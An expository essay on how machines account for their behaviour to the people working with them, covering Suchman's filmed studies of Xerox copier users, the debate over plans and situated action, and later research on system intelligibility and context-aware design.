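# Accountability and explanation by machines that work with people

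## What it means for a machine to account for itself

People who work with a machine that acts partly on its own, such as a robot, a driverless car or a program that writes software, need to know what it is doing, why, and whether it has understood what they want. Computer scientists usually call this a problem of explanation or transparency. Sociologists use a broader word, account, for anything said, shown or done that makes an action understandable to someone else, such as a spoken reason, a warning light or a change of pace. Much of the sociological work on machines goes back to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied people using a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the early 1980s. She drew on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people make ordinary activities recognisable to one another.

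Two people carrying a table through a doorway rarely discuss it. One slows down, tilts her end and takes half a step to the left. The other, walking backwards and unable to see the door, feels the tilt and follows. Neither has explained anything, but he knows from the tilt which way the table is about to go, and she knows he noticed because he followed.

Mielke, Townsend and Killpack (2017), in *Analysis of Rigid Extended Object Co-Manipulation by Human Dyads*, measured this kind of exchange in 21 pairs of volunteers who moved a wooden board weighing about ten kilograms. A tablet on the board showed the leader where to go. The follower got no instructions and wore a blindfold in half the tasks, so that the board was the only means of communication. Sensors in the leader's handles recorded the forces, and the researchers subtracted the part that accelerated the board (its mass times its acceleration),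 leaving the force that did not move it. When the blindfolded pairs stepped sideways, this remainder was almost never zero, because the partners also pulled the board away from each other. Some designers of robot controllers have treated such force as wasted effort and tried to reduce it to zero. Mielke and colleagues suggest that the pull either steadied the load or communicated intent, but their data do not settle which. *Let the Force Be With Us* tested the idea of communication more directly, with people who swung a pole between two targets by pulling on cords, and concluded that pairs do use the physical link to coordinate.

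The link carries little information, so a follower who feels a sideways push at the far end of a long object cannot easily tell a sidestep from the start of a turn. People carrying a table also feel their partner, the table's weight and its collisions all at once (Liu, 2025). The follower can make sense of the push largely because of its context, such as a nearby door, a preceding pause, or a moment when a turn would be sensible.

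### Accountable and answerable

Koschmann (2019), in *Tracing the Seminal Notion of Accountability Across the Garfinkelian Œuvre*, says that Garfinkel formally introduced the term accountability in the opening pages of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ethnomethodology is Garfinkel's name for the study of the methods people use to produce recognisable everyday activities. In his sense, an action is accountable when people do it in a way that lets others see and say what they are doing. Garfinkel also held that people use the same methods to carry out an activity and to make it recognisable. For example, the leader's tilt both turns the table and shows that it is turning.

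Spoken explanation is a small part of accounting for oneself. Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, observes that people seldom have to explain themselves aloud, because shock and crisis are exceptional, but that every action is still accountable. In his example, players make a ball game into basketball by playing it recognisably as basketball, and people refer to the rulebook mainly when somebody objects to a breach.

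In law and in ordinary speech, accountability usually means that others can call on someone to justify an action and make that person bear its consequences. Answerable is a clearer word for this. A machine's conduct can be accountable in a different sense, which is that the people working with it can tell what it is doing. A motorised carrier holding one end of a table has this quality if it slows before the door and dips before each turn, so that the person at the other end can follow easily. If it gouges the door frame, though, nobody can demand a justification from it or make it pay, and its owner or manufacturer will have to answer for the damage. A professional mover who does the same damage by swinging round without warning while her partner is walking backwards is answerable, because she can explain herself that evening and her firm will pay for the door frame, but her partner could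 not tell what she was doing as she turned.

When people interpret each other's actions, they also tend to hold each other responsible for them. Suchman's thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), takes an example from Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk). A woman who hears a man call her name can stay silent, but he will still interpret her silence. He will try again, then conclude that she is out or that she is snubbing him, and if he thinks she is snubbing him, he may hold it against her. Someone who gets no response from a machine also draws conclusions from the silence, but has nobody in the room to reproach.

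### Plans and situated actions

Suchman begins by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and keeps to it throughout the voyage. He can show the chart if someone asks what he is doing. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, current and stars as he meets them. He can point towards the island at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

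Most researchers in artificial intelligence at the time took the European navigator as the model for all purposeful action. They thought a person acts by carrying out a plan, a sequence of steps that leads from the present state to a goal, and understands other people by recognising their plans. Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s, worked this way. Its planning program worked backwards from the goal to a series of moves. A second program tracked the plan's progress by treating each planned move as done and adding a margin of error. The robot used its camera to check where it was only when the total error grew large enough.

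Suchman objects that recognising a plan is itself what needs explaining. She borrows a case from the linguist John Gumperz, in which one secretary asks another whether she will be there for the next ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. The second secretary has recognised the first one's plan, but it is hard to write a rule that explains how. A rule about secretaries and break times would cover almost no other situation, while the general principle that questions can serve as requests doesn't explain how she knew this question was about a break.

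Adding a stock of shared background knowledge does not close the gap either. Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, because each clarification added more to clarify, and the students gave up.

On the alternative view, which Suchman calls situated action, people act by responding to their circumstances, and a plan is one of the resources they use. A plan can leave out most details, as a map does, because the people using it can see what is in front of them. The two carriers may have agreed to go through the kitchen, but they do not need to agree in advance how to tilt the load at the door, since they can decide that when they get there. Afterwards they will probably say they followed the plan and leave out what they improvised. People also work out what an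 action means on the spot, using what is around them and correcting each other as they go.

The difference has practical consequences. Button and Dourish's *Technomethodology* describes a print shop where orders came in unevenly and the operators informally evened out the work. Management brought in a system whose formal model of the workflow left no room for this. The shop missed deadlines and paid for a good deal of overtime.

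Suchman's case is stronger as criticism than as theory. She grants that the planning view looks reasonable for some deliberate, instrumental tasks, and says that how people fit their actions to a particular context remains "the outstanding problem". Similarly, Button and Dourish say the research that followed her had produced a strong critique of workplace technology but had not yet worked out how to get from critique to design. Her criticism still matters for what a machine should show. The planning view treats acting as executing a plan, so a machine could account for itself by displaying its plan. If Suchman is right, the display helps, but the machine's partner must still work out what it means in the current situation and needs some way to discover a misreading.

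### Recipient design and repair

A displayed plan lacks what conversation analysts call recipient design, which means fitting an account to the particular person who receives it and to the moment. Suchman compares a coach with an instruction manual. A coach watches a student make a mistake and responds to that mistake, but has to do the work afresh each time. A manual is durable and anyone can reuse it, but its author had to write for a general reader.

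Computers seemed to offer a way to get closer to the coach. WEST, an early attempt from the late 1970s, coached children through an arithmetic game. It compared each move with the one an expert would have made from the same position. It offered advice only after several moves had pointed to the same missing skill, and never on two turns in a row. Suchman thought the results impressive, and noted that they were possible because every move was a keyboard entry and the state of the board was fully defined inside the program. This gave WEST a more complete record of the child's actions than most partners leave.

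Repair means noticing a misunderstanding and correcting it during the interaction. A child counts "four, five, six", pauses, and goes on with "eleven, eight, nine, ten". His listener says "Eleven?", so he knows that something is wrong and where. If she had said "Huh?", he would have had to find the error himself. Speakers make repairs constantly and hardly notice. A listener who says "uh huh" also contributes, by passing up a chance to object. According to Suchman, communication succeeds mainly because people can deal with trouble when it comes, and only to a small extent because they prevent it. The carriers also make a repair when the leader means to sidestep and the follower pivots. The table stops, and the leader pushes again, more slowly.

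### The self-explanatory machine

Designers have long wanted machines to be self-explanatory, which Suchman found could mean two things. The first is that a user can work out from the object what its designer meant it for, an ambition presumably as old as tools. The second, which arrived with computers, is that the machine might explain itself somewhat as a person does, by following what the user is doing and making its own behaviour reasonable in response.

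It is much harder to build a machine that explains itself as a person would than an ordinary tool, which the user interprets with whatever help the designer built in. A machine that explains itself has to work out what this user is trying to do, choose what to tell her now, and detect when the explanation has failed. All of this requires access to her situation. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of Suchman's book, argues that this access is limited because the machine registers only those user actions that change its own state, so it misses a puzzled look or a question to a colleague. Suchman thought the argument held as well in 2007 as it had twenty years before, and that users would still have to make sense of an interface however much it improved. Cameras, microphones and language models have since widened what a machine can take in, so how much of the user's situation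 it misses now varies from system to system.

It is also harder to tell whether a machine has succeeded. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA programs of the 1960s searched a typed sentence for a keyword and transformed the sentence by a rule attached to that word. One version imitated a psychotherapist, and its users found purpose in the replies. When a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", people assume he has a reason. Garfinkel got a similar result without a computer when he had students ask yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students found advice in the answers, and when two answers clashed, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose. A user's feeling that a machine has explained itself is therefore poor evidence that it has. Weizenbaum saw that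 ELIZA worked by concealing its lack of understanding, and that a program meant for real communication would have to reveal it.

ELIZA also shows how much an explanation of a computation can differ from an account that a partner can use. The keyword and the rule fully explain why the program printed what it did, which is what a programmer needs in order to change the replies. A user wondering whether to rephrase would get more help from a message that the program had found no word it could use. She would learn almost nothing about the mechanism from this message, but she would know what to do next. The message also has to be true, because users can carry on without difficulty under a false impression, as ELIZA's did. Procter and colleagues have since classified accounts more finely, with a computer aid for reading mammograms in mind.

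### What recordings show

Researchers often study how people deal with such machines by asking people afterwards, in questionnaires or interviews, what they remember and think of an encounter. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 studies from 1994 to 2022 that used transcribed recordings instead, mostly of people with robots, voice assistants and animated characters.

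The two methods differ most when something goes wrong. When a machine responds wrongly, it gives no indication of the cause, so users tend to treat the problem as mishearing, whatever the cause is. They repeat themselves, then rephrase. In a study by Stommel and colleagues, a robot gave a health survey to people over seventy. When rephrasing failed, participants used a command such as "skip", or changed their answer to one that let the robot's script move on. The survey data don't show which answers were changed this way, and a form asking whether the interview had gone well would probably not have revealed it.

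Recordings also show effects of timing that people could hardly have reported themselves. Museum visitors responded more consistently when a robot turned its head to them as it was finishing a statement than when it turned at less relevant points, such as mid-sentence. Small sounds can matter as much. Pelikan and colleagues filmed families with Cozmo, a toy robot that bleeps but does not talk. After a "happy" display people went on with the game, and after a "sad" one they went back to put something right, so the sound prompted a repair without any spoken explanation. On Nao, a talking robot, designers had added bleeps to mark when it was listening. People often spoke over these, and the bleeps regularly caused confusion.

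People's actions also show that they treat a machine in more than one way. Payr followed how one participant interacted with a rabbit-shaped health coach over ten days. Sometimes she made an excuse before leaving, as she might with a person, but increasingly she walked off without one. This is a single case, but asking her in an interview whether the rabbit was a companion or an appliance would have pushed her towards one answer.

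Only 11 of the 53 reviewed studies used encounters that would have happened without the researchers, and Mlynář and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality. Their last search was in December 2022 and they found just two studies of chatbots, so the review offers little evidence about today's language models. Its observations about unequal access probably carry over better than those about clumsy speech recognition. Some of the robots stopped listening while they spoke, to avoid picking up their own voices, and a person who answered early had no way of knowing that the robot could not hear her. The recurring remedy across the studies is feedback about the kind of trouble. If she learns that the robot was not listening, she can wait and repeat herself rather than change her words, as she probably would if she learned only that it did not understand.

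## A photocopier that gave its users instructions

In the early 1980s, customers told Xerox that one of its large photocopiers was too complicated. This puzzled the designers, since even an elaborate photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching newcomers try the copier with written instructions. They were plainly confused. She was confused too, and this persuaded her that she would need film to find out what was going wrong.

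*On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* (Duguid, 2012) points out that a copier with a hundred functions has no commercial advantage over a rival's with fifty if customers can use only the same three or four on both. Longer instructions threatened to overwhelm people, and someone reportedly proposed a second set to explain the first. Xerox tried attaching a computer and screen to the copier instead. This "expert help system" was supposed to find out what each user wanted to do and give her each instruction when she needed it.

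### How the program chose an instruction

A session began with a screen of questions about whether the original was bound or on standard paper, how many copies the user wanted, and whether they should be two-sided, stapled or reduced. The answers described a job, and the designers had written a plan, or series of steps, for each kind of job. The program showed the steps one screen at a time, in words and drawings. The designers assumed that anyone who followed the instructions was carrying out the plan.

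The copier's sensors registered changes in its state, such as a cover closing or paper going into the feeder. The designers ended each screen of instructions with an action that the copier could detect, and that action brought up the next screen. The copier might not be able to detect whether the user had followed the other instructions on the screen. For example, the instructions on one screen were to lay the original face down on the glass and slide a cover over it. The copier detected the cover, and the next screen appeared whether or not the user had placed the page properly.

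Many of the troubles Suchman recorded came from one job, making two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier made two-sided copies from loose sheets in an automatic feeder, so the user first had to copy the journal onto loose sheets, one page at a time, and then put this master copy in the feeder. To reach the glass, she pulled a latch labelled "Bound Document Aid" and lifted the feeder out of the way. The glass also had a small sliding cover.

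The program worked backwards from the last step, printing. It first checked whether the copier had finished printing. If not, it checked whether the requirements for printing were met: the right settings, a raised feeder, a closed cover and a machine ready to start. Each requirement was linked to the earlier step that would meet it, so when the program found one unmet, it went back to that step and showed the instruction. Whenever the user changed the machine's state, the program started checking again from the last step.

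The photocopier's program spared people instructions they had already followed. Two users with a journal on the glass realised that its pages were larger than standard paper. They went back to the questions, asked for a reduction, and predicted that the screen would soon offer the Start button. It did. The feeder was still up and the cover still closed, so the program skipped the instructions for both. The program had no record of what the two users had done earlier and could not detect whether there was a journal on the glass.

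Later the same users got stuck because of that missing record. They had finished the master copy and run off two-sided copies, but the pages were in the wrong order, so they started again. They left the job description alone, since they still wanted two-sided copies of a journal. The screen then showed the instruction to raise the feeder and begin copying the journal, which they had already done. One of them expected the machine to carry on once it realised this. When nothing had happened after eight seconds, they went back to the job questions, left every answer as it was and returned to the same instruction. Then they opened and closed the feeder, hoping to trick the machine into moving on. Suchman notes that opening and closing the small cover would have worked. Finally they returned to the questions and changed their answer about whether the original was bound. "Not anymore," one of them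 said. Their first answer had correctly described the job as a whole, but the program needed an answer about their next step.

### Filming first-time users

Suchman filmed people who had never used the help system, gave them jobs that had caused newcomers trouble in offices, and left them alone with the machine. The designers meant the copier to be self-explanatory, so beginners were a fair test of it. Beginners also struggle visibly with things that practised users do without anyone noticing.

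She encouraged people to work in pairs. Two people sharing a copier have to tell each other what they think the task is, what they have done and why they want to try something else, so they explain their thinking without a researcher having to ask. Duguid reports that one pair consisted of a senior computational linguist at the research centre and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Unfamiliarity with computers is unlikely to explain the trouble they had. Their film became known as "When User Hits Machine" and can look like deliberate comedy.

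The films show in detail how trouble develops, but not how common it was, because Suchman chose jobs she knew to be difficult and picked out the revealing passages.

Written instructions always leave out some of the work of following them, and people learn which details matter only by trying. Suchman borrows an example from Amerine and Bilmes, who watched eight- and nine-year-olds do a science experiment with two equivalent pans of water. One child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second. The class decided that the second pan was lucky, and soon nobody would use the first. An adult knows that the choice of pan doesn't matter, but someone using an unfamiliar copier is closer to the children's position, because when the result is wrong, any of the small things she did might be the reason.

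Suchman transcribed the films in four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the copier could not detect, such as reading aloud, pointing or studying a drawing. The second held the few actions the copier could detect, the third held the effects the users could see, mainly changes of screen, and the fourth held the designers' rationale for those effects. The two middle columns contained everything that passed between the people and the machine. By comparing the outer columns, Suchman could find the exact moment when what the users thought they were doing began to differ from what the designers had assumed.

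The columns also show lucky coincidences. One user read that she needed the Bound Document Aid and had begun to ask where it was when a drawing of it appeared. The screen changed because the copier had finished adjusting its settings, and it would have changed at that moment even if she had said nothing, but the drawing looked like an answer to her question.

### Approval, silence and repetition

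In conversation, people treat whatever follows their turn as a response to it if they can. Someone who asks a friend whether she is coming and hears "I have to work" takes this as a no. Users read the copier's screens the same way. When a new instruction appeared after they did something, they concluded that they had done it correctly. The design relied on this inference, but a new screen seemed to confirm every step on the previous one, including steps the copier could not detect.

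When nothing happened, users inferred that they still had something to do, and this often helped them. In one film, the screen displays an instruction to remove the copies from the output tray, but a user takes papers out of the feeder instead. After fifteen seconds with no change, her partner looks at the screen again and finds the output tray in the drawing, and they correct the mistake.

A repeated instruction was much harder to interpret. It could mean that the user should do the same thing again, as it did when she had more pages to copy. It could also mean that she had made a mistake, which is how people usually understand someone who repeats a request. A third possibility, with no counterpart in conversation, was that she had undone an earlier step and the copier's backwards check had returned to it.

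This happened to several pairs. When they read the instruction to slide the document cover to the left, they mistook the whole raised feeder for the cover and shut it. That undid the previous step, so the copier went back to the instruction to raise the feeder. One pair thought this was a new instruction, and so took it as a sign that they had done the last step correctly. One of them remarked that she had not slid anything to the left, only banged it down, but the screen had changed, so they went on. Unluckily, shutting the feeder was the only mistake the copier would have responded to at that point. If it had not responded, they would probably have gone back to the drawing.

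Once people saw that they were repeating the same steps, they looked for reasons. Another pair first decided that the copier must be about to continue by itself, and waited. Then one of them asked why it wanted the feeder up again. The reason shown on the screen was to allow the user to place the document on the glass. The designers had written this for any user on any occasion, but she took it as a diagnosis of her own case and concluded that their journal was in the wrong position. The copier could not detect how the journal lay. The students who took advice from a counsellor answering at random did something similar.

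Asking the machine for help did not work either. A pair who selected "Help" during this loop got help with the job questions, because those were on the screen. Pairs escaped by following the repeated instructions more slowly until someone noticed the small cover.

People rarely repeat an instruction word for word to someone who has misunderstood it. They rephrase it or add something, which helps the listener see where the trouble might be. The copier showed identical text, so its users could not tell why the instruction was repeated. A message that the feeder was closed but the small cover was still open would probably have ended the loop. The program already checked the position of both, so this would have needed no new sensor.

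### One copy instead of five

Two people wanted five two-sided copies of a journal. They copied the first page, and a single sheet came out. This was correct, because the sheet was the first page of the master copy and the five copies would come later. The screen then showed the next instruction, to slide the cover back and remove the original.

The new instruction suggested that all was well, but the tray held one sheet and the users had asked for five. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. The other asked what they should do, and both studied the screen in silence. They wanted a remedy, but the screen showed only the next step in a procedure they believed had failed.

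Suchman calls this a false alarm. The users had misunderstood the procedure but thought the machine had misunderstood them. An overview at the start had explained that they would first make a loose copy and then put it in the feeder, but evidently they still assumed that the first round of copying would produce the finished copies.

The confusion continued later in the same film, when the two users thought they had reached the end of the copying, expected the machine to make the other four copies by itself, and waited eleven seconds. They still had one instruction to follow, which was to lower the feeder once there were no more pages. The designers treated this as the start of the second stage, but to the users it could only look like tidying up, which Suchman compares to putting away the bowls after baking a cake. The users guessed that they would have to go through the whole procedure five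 times.

The copier could have prevented this without more information about these users. A message beside the first sheet, explaining that it belonged to the master copy and that the five copies would follow, would have answered their question. Designers have difficulty foreseeing that question among all the others. The help system tried to cover "how", "where" and "why" for every instruction, and often succeeded, but on one film the screen explains why the user should close the cover while the users are trying to work out which part the cover is.

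### One page at a time

Suchman's other main episode begins with a real mistake that nobody noticed. Two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The screen displayed an instruction to put all the originals in the feeder, but one of the users put in only the first page. Nothing on the film suggests that they read the instruction. Earlier copiers took one page at a time, so the users probably believed they already knew what to do. Suchman suspects that this kind of belief explains much of designers' common complaint that people ignore instructions.

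What followed looks like this in a shortened version of her four columns.

| What the copier could not detect | What the copier could detect | What the users could see | What the designers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet is the first page of three | A sheet enters the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The whole document is in the feeder |
| A user asks whether it made four of the first page | A press of Start | Four copies, and a message that the copies are complete | The job is finished |
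| She takes out page one to make room for page two | The feeder is empty | An instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing up |
| She puts in page two for the next round | The feeder holds a sheet | An instruction to remove the originals | The user still has an original to remove |

Each screen fit both the copier's state and the user's understanding of what was happening. The message that the copies were complete was true of the sheet in the feeder, and the user could take it to mean that page one was done. She was so sure of the next step that she held page two over the feeder and asked only whether the screen had told her to put it in yet. When the instruction to remove the original appeared, she read it as a description of what she had just done, since she had moved the first page and put in the second. She then waited for the copier to start, but it would do nothing until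 she took the second page out.

Researchers on conversation call this kind of misunderstanding a garden path. It goes unnoticed when it happens and comes to light later, when its source is hard to trace. It happens between people too, but they have more chances to catch it. In one recorded consultation, a doctor asked a patient whether he had palpitations. He said no, and added that his feet did not hurt but sometimes swelled. "No" was an acceptable answer to the question, just as a page in the feeder was an acceptable response to the photocopier's instruction. But the doctor realized from the remark about his feet that he had not understood the word "palpitations", so she explained it and asked again.

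The copier's user also showed she was unsure what it had done when she asked whether it had made four copies of the first page, but her question reached only her partner and the camera.

### The dispute over plans

Suchman concluded that the designers had confused plans with the actions plans describe. A plan directly determined what the copier did, but the user had to discover the plan by working out what each instruction meant for the objects in front of her.

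Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, disputed the wider theory behind this. Herbert Simon and Newell had spent decades building programs that simulate human thinking, on the theory that the mind is a physical symbol system. Such a system stores patterns that stand for things, compares them, and uses them to produce actions. Vera and Simon argued that situated action fits this description well. In their account, a driver who follows a bend without thinking turns the scene on her retina into a symbol for "the road curves left", which memory links to another for "turn left". She is unaware of most of these steps, but people are unaware of much of their mental processing, whether or not it uses symbols.

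Vera and Simon attacked an example about plans from the 1987 book version of Suchman's thesis. She wrote that a canoeist may plan a route down some rapids, but in the water will effectively abandon the plan and fall back on skill. They answered that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. In their view, a good plan is a strategy for selecting each move according to current information, not a fixed list of movements, and it includes ways of recovering when the canoe goes off course. They agreed with Suchman that planning without any feedback from the situation fails.

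Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. She asks researchers in artificial intelligence to stop treating plans as what controls the action, but she does not deny that plans exist or require researchers to give them up. Duguid thinks that critics who cast situated action as an alternative to planning chose a view that is easy to refute, because people obviously do plan. Clancey's (1993) reply, *Situated Action*, addressed whether structures in the brain are at all like the symbols that people write and read, a separate question on which the copier films have no bearing.

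This case bears on the dispute about plans. The help system already had some of the flexibility that Vera and Simon wanted, since its backwards check chose each instruction according to the machine's current state. It failed the pair who had finished their master copy because that state didn't include the fact that they had already made it. Vera and Simon could fairly say that a better program would have kept a record. Suchman could answer that the designers learned which fact to record only after the users had got stuck, and that the next pair would need a different one. Both points seem right, so the question is partly how many such facts a designer can supply, and arguments about symbols will not settle that.

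Vera and Simon also doubt that any complex tool can be easy to use at first contact, since even dealings between people depend on learning. This counts against the hopes of the copier's designers. It also limits what the films can prove, because some of the filmed trouble would certainly have faded with practice. Suchman says that part of becoming proficient was discovering that telling the machine "we did that" never helped, because it responded only to actions.

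### Whether better sensors would have been enough

Duguid separates practical problems, which more computing power may solve, from problems of principle, where people have misconceived the task. He reads Suchman's criticism as being about a problem of principle. In 2012 he gave natural-language processing as an example of what growing computing power had failed to deliver, and compared the jokes about Apple's Siri with those about a handheld computer of the early 1990s. Language models have since made that example out of date, so at least some of what looked like a problem of principle was practical.

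The filmed troubles do not all have the same cause. In the loop with the feeder, the program had the information it needed, but the designers had provided no message to convey it. A simple comparison might have stopped the user who loaded one page, because the opening questions included roughly how many images the job involved, and the copier could have counted the sheets. Suchman accepts that one can imagine such a test, but replies that it would only stand in for what an onlooker learns from the users' talk, and that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. The false alarm is a stronger case for her. The users had done everything correctly, so even many more sensors for covers and paper would have detected nothing wrong. The only evidence of trouble was what the two people said and how long they stared at the screen.

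Studies of people instructing each other help to separate the effect of seeing the learner from the effect of being able to respond to her. In Burke's 1982 thesis, which Suchman discusses, instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audiotape and in writing. The difference between speech and writing mattered less than whether the two people could respond to each other. Face to face, instructors began with a brief description and watched to see whether it was enough. On tape and on paper, they described everything at length, apparently to prevent problems they could not correct later. The telephone instructors could not see the pump either, but they listened for a "yes" or for the learner repeating the instruction in her own words, and adjusted what they said next. Cohen compared the telephone with a keyboard for the same task. Instructors on the telephone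 more often asked the learner to find a part before telling her what to do with it, and checked whether she had found it.

A telephone instructor therefore has less access to the equipment than the copier's program had through its sensors, but she guides the learner better because she can ask which part the learner is holding and use the answer. Doing so requires an understanding of both pumps and people, so the comparison does not show that adding a microphone would have solved the copier's problems. It suggests that the users needed a way to report their trouble and a partner who could understand the report, and that extra sensors would have been a poor substitute for either.

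A machine that hears and sees its users has access to much of what Suchman put in her left-hand column. It still has to pick out the remark in two people's talk that reveals a misunderstanding, and decide whether to interrupt. People make this decision constantly, weighing the effort of clearing something up against the risk of letting it pass. The doctor thought palpitations worth a second attempt. If the copier had asked about the missing pages, the user with three pages would have avoided a wasted run, but users with only one page to copy would have had to answer the question too.

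## Offices and homes that act on what they sense

In the 1990s Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England, treated Suchman's criticism as a problem in how programmers build software. If people improvise, they need to know what a machine is doing at moments its designers did not plan for. Dourish began to look for a technical answer in *Accounting for System Behaviour* (1995). *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts* (1996), by Dourish, Adler and Smith, proposed that software should carry an account of its own behaviour, produced by the same structure that produces the behaviour.

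### What a progress bar hides

Suppose someone drags a file from her own disk to a folder on another computer in the office. The progress bar stops at 40 per cent, and a message appears saying that the remote disk is unavailable. She might reasonably think that 40 per cent of the file has arrived, but most likely none of it has, because her machine read that much from its own disk before it first tried to reach the other computer. The network cable may not even have been plugged in. More dangerously, the bar can also reach 100 per cent before an error message appears saying that the remote disk filled up after 40 per cent of the file.

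The designers had made a remote folder look just like a local one so that users would not have to think about the difference. But the file passes through a chain of temporary stores between the two disks. The progress bar measures the flow at one point in that chain, and the screen doesn't show which point. Dourish and his co-authors wanted the software to display a simplified view of the chain and mark where the bar was attached. The user could then see that the bar was counting what had left her disk, and could move it further along the chain to count what had arrived.

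The part of a program that draws the screen usually gets information about the rest of the program in one of two ways. Its designers can build in detailed knowledge of each application, which makes the display accurate, but they must then rewrite it for each new application. Or the display can rely on indirect signs, such as disk and network activity, which works with any application but can produce a result that fits all the signs and is still wrong. Dourish and colleagues proposed that each component should supply a description of its own behaviour. They required the description and the behaviour to be causally connected, so that a change in the behaviour changes the description, and a user can change the behaviour by altering the description.

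They also imagined a copier that runs out of paper halfway through making six double-sided copies of a twenty-page document. Depending on how that model works, it may have made three complete copies or six half-copies. The user needs to know which it was to decide whether to wait, let a colleague in a hurry use the machine, or go to another copier. A general-purpose control panel can show this only if the copier reports it.

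An account of this kind may leave things out, but what it includes must be accurate. A copier could describe itself as handling one page at a time even though several are moving through it at once. It would then have to be able to reach a state that matches this description whenever a user might step in. This is demanding because a simplification made for the user's benefit limits how the engineers can run the machine.

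Dourish and colleagues reported no trial with users. They also knew which failure they wanted to explain when they chose what to show in the file example. A designer who had not seen that failure might have left out the detail that mattered. Suchman raised a similar difficulty about recording the right facts for the copier's users. The proposal does solve a different problem, since whatever the designer chooses to show will be true of the machine.

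### Why a building should defer to the people in it

By 2001 researchers were building offices and homes that acted without being asked, based on what their sensors detected. They called these systems context aware. One design redirected a person's telephone calls as he walked from office to office, on the assumption that he wanted them to follow him.

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, who worked at the research centre where Suchman had filmed the photocopier, argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that systems like these could not simply act on people's behalf. They described a woman dictating a document in a context-aware building when someone asks to be connected to her. The right response depends on whether she is in a library or her bedroom, whether she is dictating a resignation letter, how she gets on with the caller, what mood she is in and what she is wearing. No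 sensor reliably picks up most of this. Asking people to keep the system informed does not work either, because they forget to update even simple settings such as whether they accept calls.

A thermostat has the same limit on a small scale. It measures temperature, but not whether a room is too hot for the person in it. A woman back from a run may find her usual setting stifling. The design is still good because she can turn it down. It also displays the target temperature, so if the room stays hot, she can work out that the air conditioning is broken. A hidden thermostat with no display might work just as well technically but would be much worse for her.

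Bellotti and Edwards called this quality intelligibility. A system that acts on what it infers must be able to show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They set out four principles:

1. Inform people of what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation.
2. Give feedback before an action, on what will happen, and during and after it, on what is happening and what has happened.
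3. Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, particularly when they share restricted information.
4. Give people control over actions that affect them, whether the system or another user takes them, and defer to them when interests conflict.

Both authors knew of systems that had gone wrong because they lacked the first two. One system, PEPYS, recorded people's movements around the Cambridge laboratory and inferred what they were doing, often incorrectly, without giving them any sign of this. One author learned that PEPYS had already been recording her movements when she volunteered to use it.

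The third principle concerns what people can see of each other. An experimental system at Apple played sounds when other users opened the public folders on someone's computer. People had chosen to share these folders, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers looked through them. In a shared room, the owner could have seen the visitor, who would probably have behaved with that in mind. Bellotti and Edwards wanted systems that connect people to restore this visibility, which they called accountability. Both senses of the word apply, because the folder's owner could tell what the visitor was doing and would know whom to ask about it.

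### A rule for sharing notes

Bellotti and Edwards argued that people's control over a system depends on how easily they can get the result they want, and that they need not approve every step. A system that may not act alone can therefore still be useful without pestering its users with questions. How much it should ask depends on how much doubt there is about what they want.

A system that detects several people's devices in one room might infer a meeting and prepare to share their notes. The inference is risky because Bellotti and Edwards had found in earlier research that many people were uncomfortable with sharing notes. If the four people present have met every Monday for a year and have always shared, there is only slight doubt, so the system can share the notes, show that it has done so and offer an easy way to undo it. If a visitor from a client joins them one Monday, the doubt is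 significant, and the system should name the people who would receive the notes and wait for confirmation, much as coding tools now ask permission before they run a command. If the people in the room are strangers at a conference, the system has no basis for guessing and should offer a choice, such as sharing with nobody, with named people or with everyone.

Microsoft Word's automatic corrections allowed for only slight doubt about what the user wanted. The corrections were usually right, but the wrong ones were hard to stop, and the two authors said most people they knew often found the feature infuriating.

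The rule accounts for doubt but not for the harm a mistake could do. A Word user who reverses a mistaken correction loses only a few seconds. But if the notes contain a frank remark about a colleague, that colleague may have read it before anyone presses undo. Actions that people cannot take back seem to need confirmation even when the doubt is slight. Elsewhere in the essay, Bellotti and Edwards listed dialogue boxes that confirm irreversible actions among the familiar kinds of feedback, but they did not include irreversibility in the rule.

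The rule also requires the system to estimate how uncertain its conclusions are, and on this point they objected to a popular way of building such systems. Anind Dey, Daniel Salber and Gregory Abowd had proposed a framework in which separate components read the sensors, interpreted the readings and combined the results. An application would receive only the conclusion, for example that a meeting was in progress. Programmers could then reuse the same components in many applications.

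An application that receives only a conclusion cannot explain it. In the notes example, people might want to know whether the system had linked their devices by infrared, which needs a clear line of sight, or by radio, which could also reach someone in the next room, but the application would not have that information. It would also have no information about whether the doubt was slight or significant, so it would have no basis for either acting or asking the user first. Dourish's progress bar had a similar weakness, because the part of the software that communicated with the user had no access to the workings of the part that did the job.

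Bellotti and Edwards accepted that separate components make software easier to build, but asked designers to alter them where necessary so that users could see the grounds for a conclusion. Their objection therefore applies to components that pass on only a conclusion. A component that also passed on its evidence and degree of confidence would answer most of the objection, and Dey himself later worked on applications that did this.

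### Asking why and why not

In 2009 Brian Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested explanations in a controlled experiment with more than 200 people. Participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then took a test of their understanding. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

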